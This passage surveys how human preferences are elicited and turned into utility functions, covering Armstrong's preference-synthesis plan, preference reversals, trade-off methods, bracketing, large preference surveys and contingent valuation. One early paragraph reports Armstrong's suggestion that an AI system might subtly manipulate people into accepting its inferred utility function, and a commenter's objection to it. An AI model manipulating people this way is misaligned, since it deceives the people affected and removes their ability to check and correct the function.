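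Under this plan, the system first finds the person's partial preferences and the strength of each, partly by asking short hypothetical questions that are unlikely to sway the answer. It groups similar preferences and extends them to situations the person hasn't considered. Then it adds them up, giving more weight to the stronger ones, so that conflicting preferences lead to a compromise.

Armstrong thinks preferences about what kind of person to be are more fragile, so he treats them differently. His default rule favours a life that scores 5 on both honesty and courage over one that scores 10 on honesty and 0 on courage, even though the totals are equal. People's preferences about their own preferences can then adjust the result. For example, a wish to be more generous increases the weight of generous impulses.

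Armstrong wants a utility function because he expects inconsistent preferences to drift over time, and he would rather start from something stable. He aims for an adequate result, not a uniquely correct one, and many of the default rules are his own choices. When he published the plan, he put the chance that it could lead to safe AI at 10% or slightly more.

In the Future of Life Institute interview, he says that contradictory and changeable values are relatively easy to handle, and that the hard part is that values are underdefined. Suppose an elected leader begins to act like a dictator. People believe they should resist tyranny and accept election results, but many have no view about a case that involves both. A system that extends their partial preferences to this case has to add something that questions about the familiar cases could not have revealed.

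Readers of the plan pressed this point. One said they valued positive conscious experiences but had no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having one, and they doubted that standard machine learning could work it out. Armstrong agreed that it couldn't yet, but said the problem belonged to an earlier step, in which the system connects people's concepts to things in the world.

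Another reader argued that there are no "actual preferences" apart from some model of the person, so the system would have nothing to check its result against. Armstrong preferred to say that people have inconsistent preferences, and that the system should look for a good approximation to them. A third reader worried that many people have terrible views about what their values should be, and that the plan could make those views permanent. Armstrong answered that he would then give more weight to those people's ordinary preferences.

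He also expected people to object when a machine told them what they really wanted, even if it was right. He suggested that, if the utility function seemed safe, the system might subtly manipulate people into accepting it. A commenter asked why the system shouldn't let people change the function instead, since anyone who discovered the manipulation would stop trusting the system. Manipulation also makes it harder to check the function, because a person's agreement is one of the few available signs that it describes them correctly, and agreement the system produced isn't evidence of that.

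## Laboratory experiments on how the question changes the answer

Someone with a single utility function should reveal the same exchange rate between two goods whether they choose between options, adjust one option to match another, or put a price on each. Psychologists and economists have tested this for more than fifty years, and these methods often yield different rates.

### Choosing and matching

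Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, asked people about two road safety programmes for Israel, where about 600 people a year were dying in traffic accidents. Programme X would cut deaths to 500 a year and cost $55 million. Programme Y would cut them to 570 and cost $12 million. Some people chose between the two. Others saw the problem with one cost missing and filled in the figure that would make the programmes equally good. Someone who thinks X would be as good as Y at $30 million must think $55 million is too much, and so favours Y.

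| Format | Favoured X (fewer deaths) | Favoured Y (lower cost) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | 67% | 33% |
| Matching | 4% | 96% |

Programme X saves 70 more lives than Y for an extra $43 million, or about $614,000 a life. An analyst who had only the choices would conclude that most people value a life at more than this, whereas the matching answers alone would suggest that almost everyone values it at less.

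Tversky and his colleagues called this the prominence effect, meaning that the more important attribute, here the number of deaths, counts for more in choice than in matching. One explanation is that people can base a choice on a simple argument, such as "lives matter more than money", but must think about amounts to fill in a missing cost. Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, found the same gap between other qualitative and quantitative tasks. People favoured the option that was better on the more important attribute more often when they chose, or judged how strongly they preferred one option, than when they matched options or named a sum of money. The results from ratings fell in between.

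*Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* (1999) attributes the effect to respondents' goals. People who want to tell two options apart look for a decisive difference, while people who want to make them equal attend more evenly to both attributes. Three studies supported this account, which implies that analysts can't necessarily eliminate the effect by replacing a matching question with a series of choices that narrow down the point of indifference, because respondents may still be trying to make the options equal.

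Slovic, Griffin and Tversky's *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice* proposes that people also give more weight to information in the same units as their answer. The researchers tested this with a prediction task that didn't depend on the students' own values. They gave 77 students the previous year's market value of twelve large companies, in dollars, and each company's rank by profit. Half the students predicted the new market values in dollars, and half predicted the companies' ranks by market value. In 21 pairs, one company had the higher past value and the other had the better profit rank. Students who answered in dollars favoured the company with the higher past value 72% of the time, compared with 39% for those who answered in ranks. On average, the first group put Chevron above Dow Chemical, while the second group reversed that order. The researchers offered $75 for the most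 accurate predictions.

We can't correct for these effects by assuming that choice always exaggerates the more important attribute. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* (Lemli and Landy, 2025) reports three studies in which a total of 500 people judged pairs of treatments, one more effective and the other better for patients' quality of life. Participants gave more weight to effectiveness in matching than in choice or rating. If they considered effectiveness the more important attribute, this is the opposite of the road safety result. The results differed by format even when the same people answered in more than one.

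### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported a more striking inconsistency, now called preference reversal. Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, gives an example with two bets. The safer one offers an 8/9 chance of winning $4, and the riskier one a 1/9 chance of winning $40. When people chose between them, 71% took the safer bet. When asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 67% priced the riskier one higher. At least 38% of the participants must therefore have chosen the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one.

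To find out what causes such reversals, Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman added a sum of cash to the comparison. Suppose someone chooses the safer bet over the riskier one, but prices the safer bet at $3 and the riskier one at $7. The experimenter also offers them a choice between each bet and $4. If they take the $4 over the riskier bet, they overpriced that bet. If they take the safer bet over the $4, they underpriced the safer one. If they do neither, their choices are circular, because they prefer the safer bet to the riskier one, the riskier one to $4, and $4 to the safer one. Slovic and colleagues report that overpricing of the riskier bet caused most reversals, while circular choices and underpricing of the safer bet each accounted for less than 10%.

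The units of the answer would explain this. A price is in dollars, so people setting one pay more attention to the prize, which is also in dollars, than they do when choosing. Slovic and colleagues describe a model in which a person ranks bets by

P × Xᵃ,

where P is the chance of winning, X is the prize, and a larger a means that the prize counts for more. Take a 35/36 chance of $4 and an 11/36 chance of $16. The safer bet ranks higher if a is below about 0.83, and the riskier bet ranks higher if a is above that. Someone whose a is 0.7 when choosing and 0.9 when pricing will choose the safer bet and put a higher price on the riskier one. When the researchers fitted the model to 179 people separately, a was larger in pricing for 87% of them. Each format therefore implied a different utility function for money.

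If reversals happen because prices and prizes are both in money, they should be rarer when the prizes aren't cash. Slovic and colleagues gave 248 students three pairs of bets with cash prizes and three with prizes such as cinema passes and a trip to Hawaii. The reversal rate was 41% for the cash bets and 24% for the others. Some reversals may have remained because people can put a rough price on prizes like a cinema pass.

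Reversals should also occur without risk, as long as the options involve money. In another study, 169 students considered delayed payments, such as $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. Over four such pairs, they chose the earlier payment 74% of the time but put a higher price on it only 25% of the time. The reversal rate was 52% with pricing, but 11% when a new group instead rated each payment's attractiveness from 0 to 20. Students judged options one at a time in both versions, so that can't be the main cause. *Attentional shifts and preference reversals* (Alós-Ferrer, Jaudas and Ritschel, 2021) reports eye-tracking evidence that partly fits the explanation, as people's attention shifted when the evaluation task no longer involved money.

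Slovic and colleagues then tried four formats on the same twelve pairs of bets with 200 people. In the two matching formats, participants filled in either a missing chance of winning or a missing prize. The table gives the percentage of answers that favoured the safer bet.

| Format | All twelve pairs | 32/36 chance of $100 against 4/36 chance of $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | 76% | 84% |
| Matching the chance | 73% | 68% |
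| Matching the prize | 49% | 28% |
| Pricing each bet | 37% | 61% |

As the researchers predicted, people favoured the safer bet more when they filled in a chance than when they filled in a prize. If units were the only influence, people who chose between the bets should have favoured the safer one at a rate between those two, but they favoured it as often as people who filled in a chance. Slovic and colleagues concluded that the prominence effect also influenced the results, with the chance of winning as the more important attribute. They had seen no reason to expect this beforehand, so the experiment suggests this explanation but doesn't test it.

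### Whether there is a stable preference to report

Tversky concluded from these results that people often don't have well-defined values for a question to reveal, and instead construct a preference while answering. If he is right, most people have no particular exchange rate between lives and money until someone asks for one, and the format of the question helps determine the rate they give.

The alternative is that people have stable values but the question format distorts how they report them. The company predictions show that this can happen, since a company has only one market value whichever units the students use. An analyst who understood the distortion could correct for it, but would first have to decide which format is closest to the truth. Saying that people "overprice" risky bets assumes that their choices are right. Someone who trusted the prices could equally say that people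 undervalue risky bets when choosing.

Random error complicates the argument, because two formats can disagree even if neither is biased. Suppose everyone values a gamble at $12, and we offer them $10 for certain. Their stated values vary around $12 with a standard deviation of $2, so about 16% will state a value below $10, which implies that they prefer the cash. When they choose, they act as if the gamble's value varied around $12 with a standard deviation of $4, so about 31% will take the cash. People look more cautious when choosing, although their preferences haven't changed and the errors average zero in both formats.

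In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) work out how much disagreement such errors can explain. If preferences and errors are unrelated and each is spread symmetrically around its average, the majority must favour the same option in both formats. Tversky's example breaks this rule, because 71% of people chose the safer bet but at most 33% priced it higher.

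Most experiments don't show such a clear disagreement between choices and valuations. O'Donoghue and colleagues collected 323 earlier experiments that compared the two. In 72% of these, people looked more cautious when choosing than when valuing. The majority favoured different options in 45% of the experiments, but the disagreement was too large to attribute to the limited number of participants in only 20%. Among 424 newer experiments in which the same people answered both kinds of question, 12% showed a disagreement too large to explain in this way.

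These tests can easily miss a real difference. When O'Donoghue and colleagues linked each person's choices to their valuations in the newer data, and assumed that preferences and errors followed bell curves, they rejected stable average preferences in about 80% of 84 sets of experiments. But the differences weren't consistently in the expected direction. People were more cautious in their choices than in their valuations when comparing a sure sum with a two-outcome gamble, but the reverse was true when the gamble had three outcomes. There was no consistent difference when both options were risky gambles. The rejections might also mean that the bell-curve assumption was wrong, since the valuations were lopsided.

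The evidence undermines any simple correction for question format. An analyst who always adjusted choices to make people look less cautious would have made matters worse in about half of the 84 sets. But the evidence does not establish that people lack stable preferences.

### How misjudged chances bias the standard gamble

The standard gamble has its own bias, which comes from how people treat probabilities. On average, they give too much weight to chances below about a third and too little to chances above it. They also find certainty especially attractive.

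For the earlier patient with severe pain, living with it might really have a utility of 0.7. If an 80% chance of a cure feels like 70%, the patient answers 80%, and the analyst records a utility of 0.8. That figure overstates how good life with pain is for the patient, and a doctor who relied on it might advise against a treatment that would help. Asking the question more carefully wouldn't help if the patient already understands it but gives an 80% chance the weight of a 70% one.

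People also answer with a probability, which may draw extra attention to the risk and make the cure look even worse. Wakker and Deneffe suggest in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (1996) that both biases contribute to the very cautious answers people give to standard gambles.

### The trade-off method

Wakker and Deneffe proposed a method that avoids the problem by using two gambles in each question, so the researcher does not need to know how the person weighs the probabilities. In one of their experiments, participants imagined that they had one of two diseases and had to choose an operation before finding out which. The established operation would give them 5 more years of life if they had disease 1 and 6 years if they had disease 2. The new operation would give them only 2 years if they had disease 1. Participants said how many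 years the new operation would have to give them if they had disease 2 for the two operations to be equally good.

Call the 6 years x₀ and the answer x₁. Let w be the weight the person gives to having disease 2, whatever its real probability, so that disease 1 gets 1 − w. Since the operations are equally good,

w × u(x₁) + (1 − w) × u(2) = w × u(x₀) + (1 − w) × u(5).

Rearranging gives

w × [u(x₁) − u(x₀)] = (1 − w) × [u(5) − u(2)].

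In other words, the gain from x₀ to x₁ with disease 2 exactly makes up for the loss of three years with disease 1. The next question replaces x₀ with x₁ in the established operation, leaves the 2 and 5 years alone, and asks for a new answer, x₂. The same steps give

w × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] = (1 − w) × [u(5) − u(2)].

The right-hand sides are identical, so the left-hand sides must be equal too. Dividing both by w leaves

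u(x₂) − u(x₁) = u(x₁) − u(x₀).

The weight cancels out, so it could be 0.3, 0.6 or far from the true probability, as long as it is above zero and stays the same from one question to the next. The scales for pay and holiday were built with the same technique; here the measuring rod is the step from 2 to 5 years. The technique works under expected utility and under the leading theories in which people distort probabilities, provided that disease 2 always leads to the longer life.

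Wakker and Deneffe put four such questions to 54 students and junior doctors, and analysed the answers of 41. Twenty participants also answered standard gambles built from their own earlier answers. If people weighed probabilities correctly, the two methods would agree. These are the average results, with the utility of the shortest life set to 0 and that of the longest to 1:

| Years of life | Utility from the trade-off method | Utility from the standard gamble |
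|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 11.3 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| 17.0 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 23.1 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 31.5 | 1 | 1 |

When measured with the standard gamble, the first five extra years were worth more than the next twenty. The value of extra years declined much more gently under the trade-off method, where each equal step in utility took somewhat more years than the last.

A second experiment, with finance researchers and economics students, replaced the diseases with an election that would determine the return on an investment. The standard gamble again gave higher utilities than the trade-off method, but the gap was smaller. For the sum with a utility of 0.5 under the trade-off method, the standard gamble gave an average of 0.56, compared with 0.70 in the experiment on years of life.

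An analyst who relied on standard gambles would conclude that extra years lose their value much faster than extra money. With the trade-off method, the utility curves for years and money did not differ significantly. Wakker and Deneffe interpret this to mean that people treat risk differently when their lives are at stake, though their utility has a similar shape. This is a serious problem for comparing domains, because a bias that varies between them can look like a difference in values. However, the experiments were small and used hypothetical choices, and the two curves were similar only over the ranges the researchers chose.

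The main weakness of the method is that each question builds on the previous answer, so errors accumulate. If someone's first answer is two years too high, the next question starts from that wrong value. When errors are independent and of similar size, their combined size typically grows with the square root of the number of answers, so the typical error in the ninth answer is three times that in the first. In the standard gamble, by contrast, an error in one answer needn't affect the others.

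The questions are also harder than standard gambles, since both options are risky. Sixteen of 81 participants added the same amount each time, apparently as a shortcut, which produces a straight line whatever their real preferences. The analyst can't fix the top of the scale in advance. The analysis of the life experiment excluded four people because no length of life was long enough to balance the last question. Wakker and Deneffe recommend repeating the sequence with a different reference interval, such as 0 to 2 years, to check whether the same steps are still equal in utility.

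### Answering each question as if it stood alone

Even unbiased answers to separate questions can add up to something the respondent wouldn't want. In a problem that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981, people made two decisions that would take effect together:

| Decision | Safe option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| First | Gain $240 for certain | 25% chance of gaining $1,000 |
| Second | Lose $750 for certain | 75% chance of losing $1,000 |

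Most people (73%) took the certain gain and the risky loss. Together, these choices give a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The other two options together give a 25% chance of gaining $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case. Hardly anyone would choose the worse combination if they saw the totals.

Economists say that people bracket narrowly when they treat each decision as if it were the only one, and broadly when they consider their decisions together. In *Revealing choice bracketing*, Ellis and Freeman (2024) note that researchers had often assumed narrow bracketing without testing it against the alternatives. They tested both in experiments where participants divided money between risky investments, divided money between people, or shopped for goods whose value the experimenters had set. Between 40% and 43% of participants were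 consistent with narrow bracketing, and between 0% and 16% with broad bracketing. Many fitted neither exactly, but after allowing for how precise each model's predictions were, narrow bracketing described 74% of participants best.

The shopping experiment is especially informative because the experimenters decided what the goods were worth, so participants who ignored one purchase when making another couldn't have done so because of unusual tastes.

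Bracketing can also change what an analyst infers about risk. Suppose someone counts losses double and considers an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $160. If they judge the bet on its own, it is worth 0.5 × 160 − 0.5 × 200 = −20, so they refuse it. If they judge two such bets together, they see a 25% chance of gaining $320, a 50% chance of gaining $60 and a 25% chance of losing $200. The pair is worth 80 + 30 − 100 = 10, so they accept it. Their attitude to losses is the same in both cases, but an analyst who doesn't know how they bracket could draw the wrong conclusion from either answer. *The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk-Taking* (Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger, 2025) notes that many studies support the idea that narrow bracketing and loss aversion together make people take fewer risks, but that recent evidence suggests this happens only in highly artificial settings.

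Narrow bracketing also weakens the main test for separability, which is to repeat a question, such as a worker's choice between pay and holiday, under different circumstances. If the answer stays the same, the worker's preferences may be separable. Or the worker may have ignored everything except pay and holiday, and would choose differently if they considered how the decision fitted into the rest of their life.

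### Money, practice and second thoughts

People give inconsistent answers even when money depends on them. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit preference reversals, but found in 1979 that paying participants according to their answers didn't eliminate the effect. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1973), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, also found reversals on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, both for bets that favoured the player and for bets that didn't. Experimenters can't run the equivalent test for the road safety problem because they have no way to pay people for reporting the value of a life correctly.

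Practice has more effect when mistakes cost participants money. In 1990, Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu reported that reversals soon became rare when experimenters traded bets with participants until those who had reversed their preferences lost money. This shows that people can learn to make their prices agree with their choices, but not that either was right to begin with. In a 2009 experiment by Jacinto Braga, Steven Humphrey and Chris Starmer, repeated trading in a market reduced the usual reversals but produced new ones in the opposite direction, apparently because participants who had paid for risky bets and lost became reluctant to pay for them again.

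Trading can't provide this sort of feedback about most things a utility function is supposed to cover. Nobody repeatedly buys and sells years of life or road safety programmes, so respondents have to rely on reflection. Wakker and Deneffe recommend having people resolve the conflicts between their answers, as Savage did with his. They cite a 1994 comparison in which clients found the process more acceptable when they did this. Repeating the questions in a different format some weeks later would help show whether the revised answers reflect more than pressure from the analyst, since someone who had settled on an exchange rate should give roughly the same one again.

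## Surveys that estimate values from many people's trade-offs

Laboratory experiments usually cover a handful of bets or programmes. With surveys, researchers can ask thousands of people about many more parts of life. Combining the answers partly cancels out individual mistakes, but adding more people does not remove mistakes that most respondents share.

### A million choices about 126 aspects of life

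In *What Do People Want?* (2025), the economists Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues collected over a million choices from 3,358 Americans. They started with a list of more than 2,000 things people might want from life and concentrated on 126, which they call aspects of well-being. These range from "Your children's health" to "How much you trust the courts in your nation". Most are ends, such as financial security, rather than means, such as income.

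Respondents first rated three aspects of their own lives over the past year, using a slider from 0 ("Lowest level possible") to 100 ("Highest level possible"). They then made six choices, each between two of these aspects. Each option changed one aspect's rating by a randomly chosen 1 to 8 points. Someone who had rated their health at 58 and their family's happiness at 68 might choose between raising health to 62 and raising family happiness to 70. In about half of the sets, both options made things worse, and respondents picked the loss they minded less.

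Some of the same economists had earlier surveyed about 4,600 Americans using a simpler design (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2014, *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*). They described the changes in words such as "slightly more" and did not ask about people's current levels. The newer design uses numbers for both.

Respondents could also tick a box saying "This decision does not make sense" and give a reason. The listed reasons included that an aspect did not apply to them, that the two aspects were too similar, and that one aspect couldn't change without the other. This helps with the worry that people will press a button even when a comparison means nothing to them.

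The "hand in hand" objection is a problem for the whole design, because respondents had to assume that nothing else in their lives would change. A mother may not be able to imagine her son's health improving while she worries about him as much as before. If she chooses his health partly for the relief it would bring her, the analyst attributes some of the value of her peace of mind to his health. Adding the values of the two aspects would then count her relief twice.

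### Turning choices into marginal utilities

Let M be the marginal utility of an aspect, per point on the slider, and let Δ be the number of points on offer. Over such a small change, the gain in utility is roughly M × Δ. A respondent who makes no errors will therefore choose aspect j over aspect k if

Mj × Δj > Mk × Δk.

Benjamin and colleagues take logarithms, write m for ln(M), and add a random error that follows a bell curve. The chance of choosing j is then

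P(j over k) = Φ[(mj − mk + ln(Δj/Δk)) / σ],

where σ measures how erratic the person's answers are and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Suppose someone values a point of family happiness three times as much as a point of excitement, and we offer them either 2 points of family happiness or 3 points of excitement. The numerator is ln(3) + ln(2/3), or about 0.69. If σ is 1, they choose family happiness 76% of the time. A more careful person with the same values and a σ of 0.5 chooses it 92% of the time. But both would split their choices evenly between 1 point of family happiness and 3 points of excitement, so an analyst can work out the ratio of three from either person's choices.

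Here the sizes of the changes set the unit of utility. A Bradley-Terry scale takes its unit from the noise in people's answers, so the careful person would have appeared to care more.

The model also assumes that people's values of m for each aspect follow a bell curve around a population average. This lets an analyst use everyone else's answers to make a reasonable estimate for someone who answered few questions about an aspect. People who answer more consistently have more influence on the averages. Since choices reveal only ratios of marginal utilities, Benjamin and colleagues express each result as a multiple of the geometric mean across all 126 aspects.

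### What the respondents valued

The main estimates in *What Do People Want?* come from 574,282 choices by 896 people, about 640 each. Among parents, a point of children's health was worth about 67 times as much as a point of the average aspect. The ten most valued aspects all concerned children, partners or other loved ones. In the ranking in Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues' (2024) slides for the paper, a partner's health came second and the health of parents and siblings third.

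Life satisfaction was worth only about twice as much as the average aspect, although researchers often use it to summarize how well someone's life is going. Happiness and similar general measures had values between 1.6 and 2. Benjamin and colleagues also used a program to group related aspects by their wording. The financial security group averaged 2.7, sleep about 1, social justice 0.24, and social trust 0.21.

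For the last two figures, respondents were told to judge changes to society only by what they would mean for themselves and their loved ones (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2026, *Web Appendix for "What Do People Want?"*), so the figures don't show that people care little about justice. Respondents imagined having to move to one of two copies of Earth that differed in a single respect, and both planets would go on existing whichever one they chose. Someone who would give up a great deal to stop discrimination against strangers had no way to express this. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that altruistic concerns carry less weight once people have to trade them against family and security, but for public aspects the survey had asked people to set those concerns aside.

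Values varied far more within demographic groups than between them. The only clear difference between men and women was that women placed more value on not feeling anxious. Rich and poor respondents did not differ systematically. An analyst could therefore infer very little about someone's utility function from their age, sex and income.

Knowing how much of an aspect the person already has helps more. For many aspects, people with low ratings valued another point more highly, as we would expect if marginal utility falls. But taste can produce the opposite pattern, because someone who loves excitement may seek out more of it and still want more than other people do. Benjamin and colleagues asked respondents why people they knew might not care about getting more of each aspect: because they had plenty, or because they didn't value it. Measured value tended to fall more steeply as ratings rose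 for the aspects where respondents mostly said "plenty". The correlation was 0.41, so this explains only part of the pattern.

Average values can still predict individual choices fairly well. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) had a broadly representative sample of Americans choose between pairs of life stories with different incomes, lengths of life and working conditions. They gave the same stories to OpenAI's language model GPT-5.4, and its choices predicted a person's choices better than another person's did. A predictor can do this without knowing anything about the individual. If 75% of people prefer one of two lives, always guessing the popular one is right 75% of the time, while copying a randomly chosen person is right only 62.5% of the time.

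### How well the estimates stand up

Benjamin and colleagues later asked some of the same respondents about the aspects more directly. The marginal utilities had a correlation of 0.84 with answers to "How important is this aspect to you?", 0.87 with how eager people were to have a little more of it, and 0.93 with how much of other things they would give up to get it. So the ranking doesn't depend on one way of asking, at least for averages over many people. But all of these are statements by people from the same survey panel, so any distortion common to all of them would leave the correlations high.

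The importance ratings followed the logarithm of marginal utility. When rated importance was one standard deviation higher, marginal utility was about 4.4 times as high, and when it was two higher, marginal utility was about 20 times as high. Using ordinary importance ratings as weights would therefore make people's priorities look much more equal than their choices imply.

People may also give answers that make them look good. To test this, the researchers asked, for each aspect, whether someone might understate how much they wanted it because admitting it would look bad. Scores on this question explained 15% of the variation in the logarithms of the marginal utilities, and correcting for them left the ranking of aspects largely unchanged.

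Social desirability could still have a large effect on particular comparisons. People would be least embarrassed to want children's health and most embarrassed to want a higher income than the people around them. The fitted relationship predicts a difference of 2.69 in m between these two aspects from social desirability alone, a factor of about 15 in marginal utility. Removing the whole effect may go too far, since people may really want what their society approves of. A revised abstract of *What Do People Want?* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives a range, from estimates that take the answers at face value to ones that probably overcorrect.

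A harder problem is that a point represents different amounts on different scales. One point is a hundredth of the distance from worst to best, and that distance varies greatly. The worst outcome on the children's health scale is presumably a dying child, while the worst on the comfortable home scale is a very uncomfortable home. Some of the 67-fold advantage for children's health may therefore reflect the wider range its scale covers.

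Benjamin and colleagues repeated the analysis using standard deviations of people's ratings instead of points, and the ranking hardly changed (the correlation was 0.992). This is only limited reassurance, because a standard deviation measures how much respondents' ratings differ from one another, which has little to do with how much it matters to move from one end of the scale to the other.

The estimates also give only the slope of a person's utility function at their present position, and nobody considered a change of more than 8 points. Multiplying a slope by 50 to value a treatment that raises someone's health from 30 to 80 would probably overstate the benefit, because each point is likely to be worth less as health improves. The estimate that parents would give up 67 points of something for one point of their child's health also goes beyond the choices they were offered. The most unequal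 swap was 8 points for 1, so the figure of 67 relies on comparisons with other highly valued aspects and on the assumption that errors follow a bell curve.

All the respondents came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. They were more likely than other Americans to be under 50, to have a degree and to be unemployed. The first survey paid $4.50 and typically took careful respondents 36 minutes, and follow-up surveys paid $1.50 each. After quality checks and nine blocks of questions, only 896 (15%) of the 5,970 people who completed the first survey were included in the main estimates. They resembled the larger group in characteristics such as age and income, but people willing to answer hundreds of such questions may be unusual in other ways.

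Finally, the equation assumes that people respond fully to the size of a change, so that 4 points count twice as much as 2. Suppose they respond only half as strongly, so that their choices follow 0.5 × ln(Δj/Δk) where the analyst assumes ln(Δj/Δk). The analyst will then estimate every difference in m at twice its true size, which squares every ratio of marginal utilities. An aspect really worth about 8.2 times the average would come out at about 67 times. Respondents in this survey at least saw both numbers side by side, whereas people who value a single good on its own sometimes barely respond to its size.

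### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Clean rivers and wild birds have no market price. To value them, economists often use contingent valuation, a survey method that asks people how much they would pay for a public good. The method became commercially important after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, because courts might use such surveys to decide how much a polluter owed for damage to nature.

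In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues, with funding from Exxon, asked shoppers in Atlanta about migratory birds that die when they land on ponds of waste oil. Covering the ponds with nets would save the birds but raise the price of oil products. Separate groups considered saving different numbers of birds:

| Birds saved each year | Average payment offered | Payment per bird |
|---|---|---|
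| 2,000 | $80 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | 0.04 cents |

Saving a hundred times as many birds raised the average offer by 10%. An analyst who had surveyed only the first group and scaled its average offer in proportion to the number of birds would have predicted $8,000 for the largest number.

Falling marginal utility could explain this only if people cared a lot about saving the first 2,000 birds and almost nothing about saving more, out of a population of many millions. Kahneman later suggested that people picture one exhausted bird soaked in oil and base their offer on that picture, which stays the same however many birds would be saved.

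Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch reported a related problem in 1992, which they called embedding. They telephoned residents of the Vancouver area and asked one group what they would pay for better equipment and trained staff for disaster rescue. The median offer was $25. A second group first named a sum for disaster preparedness as a whole, then said how much of it should go to equipment and staff, for which the median was $16. A third group started with a broad package of environmental services that also covered wildlife, parks and air pollution. Their median offer for the whole package was only $50, and when they worked down to rescue equipment and staff, the median was $1.

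Kahneman and Knetsch argued that none of these figures measures the value of rescue equipment. They thought people were paying for the moral satisfaction of contributing to a good cause, and that a small cause can provide nearly as much of it as a large one. In support, they found that the causes one group rated as more satisfying to support tended to attract larger offers from another group. If they are right, the answers reflect a real preference for the act of giving, and a utility function should not treat them as the value of the equipment.

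Defenders of contingent valuation replied that the questions were too vague. Respondents had to guess what "disaster preparedness" would include, and may have guessed much the same things as "rescue equipment". Those in the second and third groups were also dividing up a sum they had already named, which is a different task from deciding what to pay. A person who has just paid for cleaner air might also reasonably want to spend less on the next good cause, though having $50 less seems too small a change to explain a drop from $25 to $1.

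The bird survey has a similar weakness. Its respondents read that the deaths amounted to "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" or "about 2%" of the birds in the region. Anyone who thought in percentages could have concluded that all three numbers were tiny. That makes the result easier to understand, but it means that the estimated value of the same birds could change depending on whether the questionnaire gives a number or a percentage.

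### Later tests and the Deepwater Horizon spill

In 1993 a US government panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow concluded that contingent valuation could give courts a useful starting point if researchers followed strict rules. The panel preferred asking people to vote for or against a programme at a stated cost rather than asking them to name a sum. It wanted researchers to remind respondents of their budgets and of other things they could buy, and to test whether people would pay more for a larger amount of the good.

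Surveys often pass this last test. In a 1997 review, the economist Richard Carson listed more than thirty studies in which stated values rose with the amount of the good. People's stated values for public goods are therefore not always insensitive to quantity, and careful descriptions seem to make them more sensitive.

To pass the test, people only have to offer more for a larger improvement, even if only slightly more. A stricter test checks whether the values of the parts add up to the value of the whole. If A and B are two improvements to a river, someone's value for both together should equal their value for A plus their value for B once they already have A. Desvousges, Kristy Mathews and Kenneth Train applied this stricter test to a survey design about river and lake quality that had passed the ordinary test, and the values of the parts added up to much more than the value of the whole.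 An analyst who valued the improvements one at a time would have overestimated what people would pay for all of them.

The largest application of the panel's approach followed the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, when an oil well operated by BP leaked into the Gulf of Mexico for almost three months. In a study published in 2017, Richard Bishop and colleagues asked a nationally representative sample of American adults to vote for or against a programme to prevent a similar spill. They first told each respondent what the programme would cost their household in a one-time tax. They varied this cost between respondents, and support fell as it rose.

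One group read that the programme would prevent damage to marshes, birds and recreation. Another group read a longer list that also included dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young sea turtles. The average household would pay at least $136 to prevent the damage on the shorter list and at least $153 to prevent the damage on the longer one. Multiplying $153 by about 112 million households gave a total of $17.2 billion.

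These results are better than the bird survey's in that people responded sensibly to both the cost and the extent of the damage. They show that a careful survey can measure whether the public values a programme at more than a given price. It is much less clear whether $17 is the right amount for the dolphins, corals, fish and turtles. The $17 adds 12.5% to the value of the shorter list, and nobody has independently measured what the extra animals are worth to people. Kahneman and Knetsch's results suggest that the estimate might have been much higher than $17 if the survey had asked about those animals alone.

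### Health states measured in years of life

Health researchers can use the time trade-off, which asks people how many years of life they would give up to avoid poor health. Governments use the results. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service in England on which treatments to fund, and since 27 August 2026 it has based this advice on a new set of values from the British public.

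The values apply to a questionnaire called the EQ-5D-5L, in which patients report how much trouble they have with mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Each of the five has five levels, which gives the 3,125 health states mentioned earlier. A "value set" assigns each state a number, where 1 is full health and 0 is being dead.

To produce the numbers in *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (2026) interviewed a representative sample of 1,200 adults, mostly by video call, about 102 of the states. Each person valued ten, according to the study's plain-language summary, *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*. Participants could point out answers they would reconsider, and the researchers dropped these. This is a modest version of the reflection Savage recommended, although it removes doubtful answers without finding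 out what people would have said instead.

Some states seem worse than death to some people, so no number of healthy years, however small, is bad enough to match them. The interviewers dealt with this by using a two-part method called the composite time trade-off, which Janssen, Oppe and colleagues (2013) tested in *Introducing the composite time trade-off*. For a state better than death, it is the ordinary time trade-off. For a state worse than death, both options begin with healthy years. Suppose someone thinks that ten healthy years followed by ten years in the state would be exactly as good as five healthy years followed by death. If u is the value of the state, then

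10 × 1 + 10 × u = 5,

so u is −0.5. The lowest value anyone can express is −1, for a person who would rather die now than live ten healthy years followed by ten in the state. Rowen and colleagues used a statistical model that allows for this floor, since some of those people might have gone lower.

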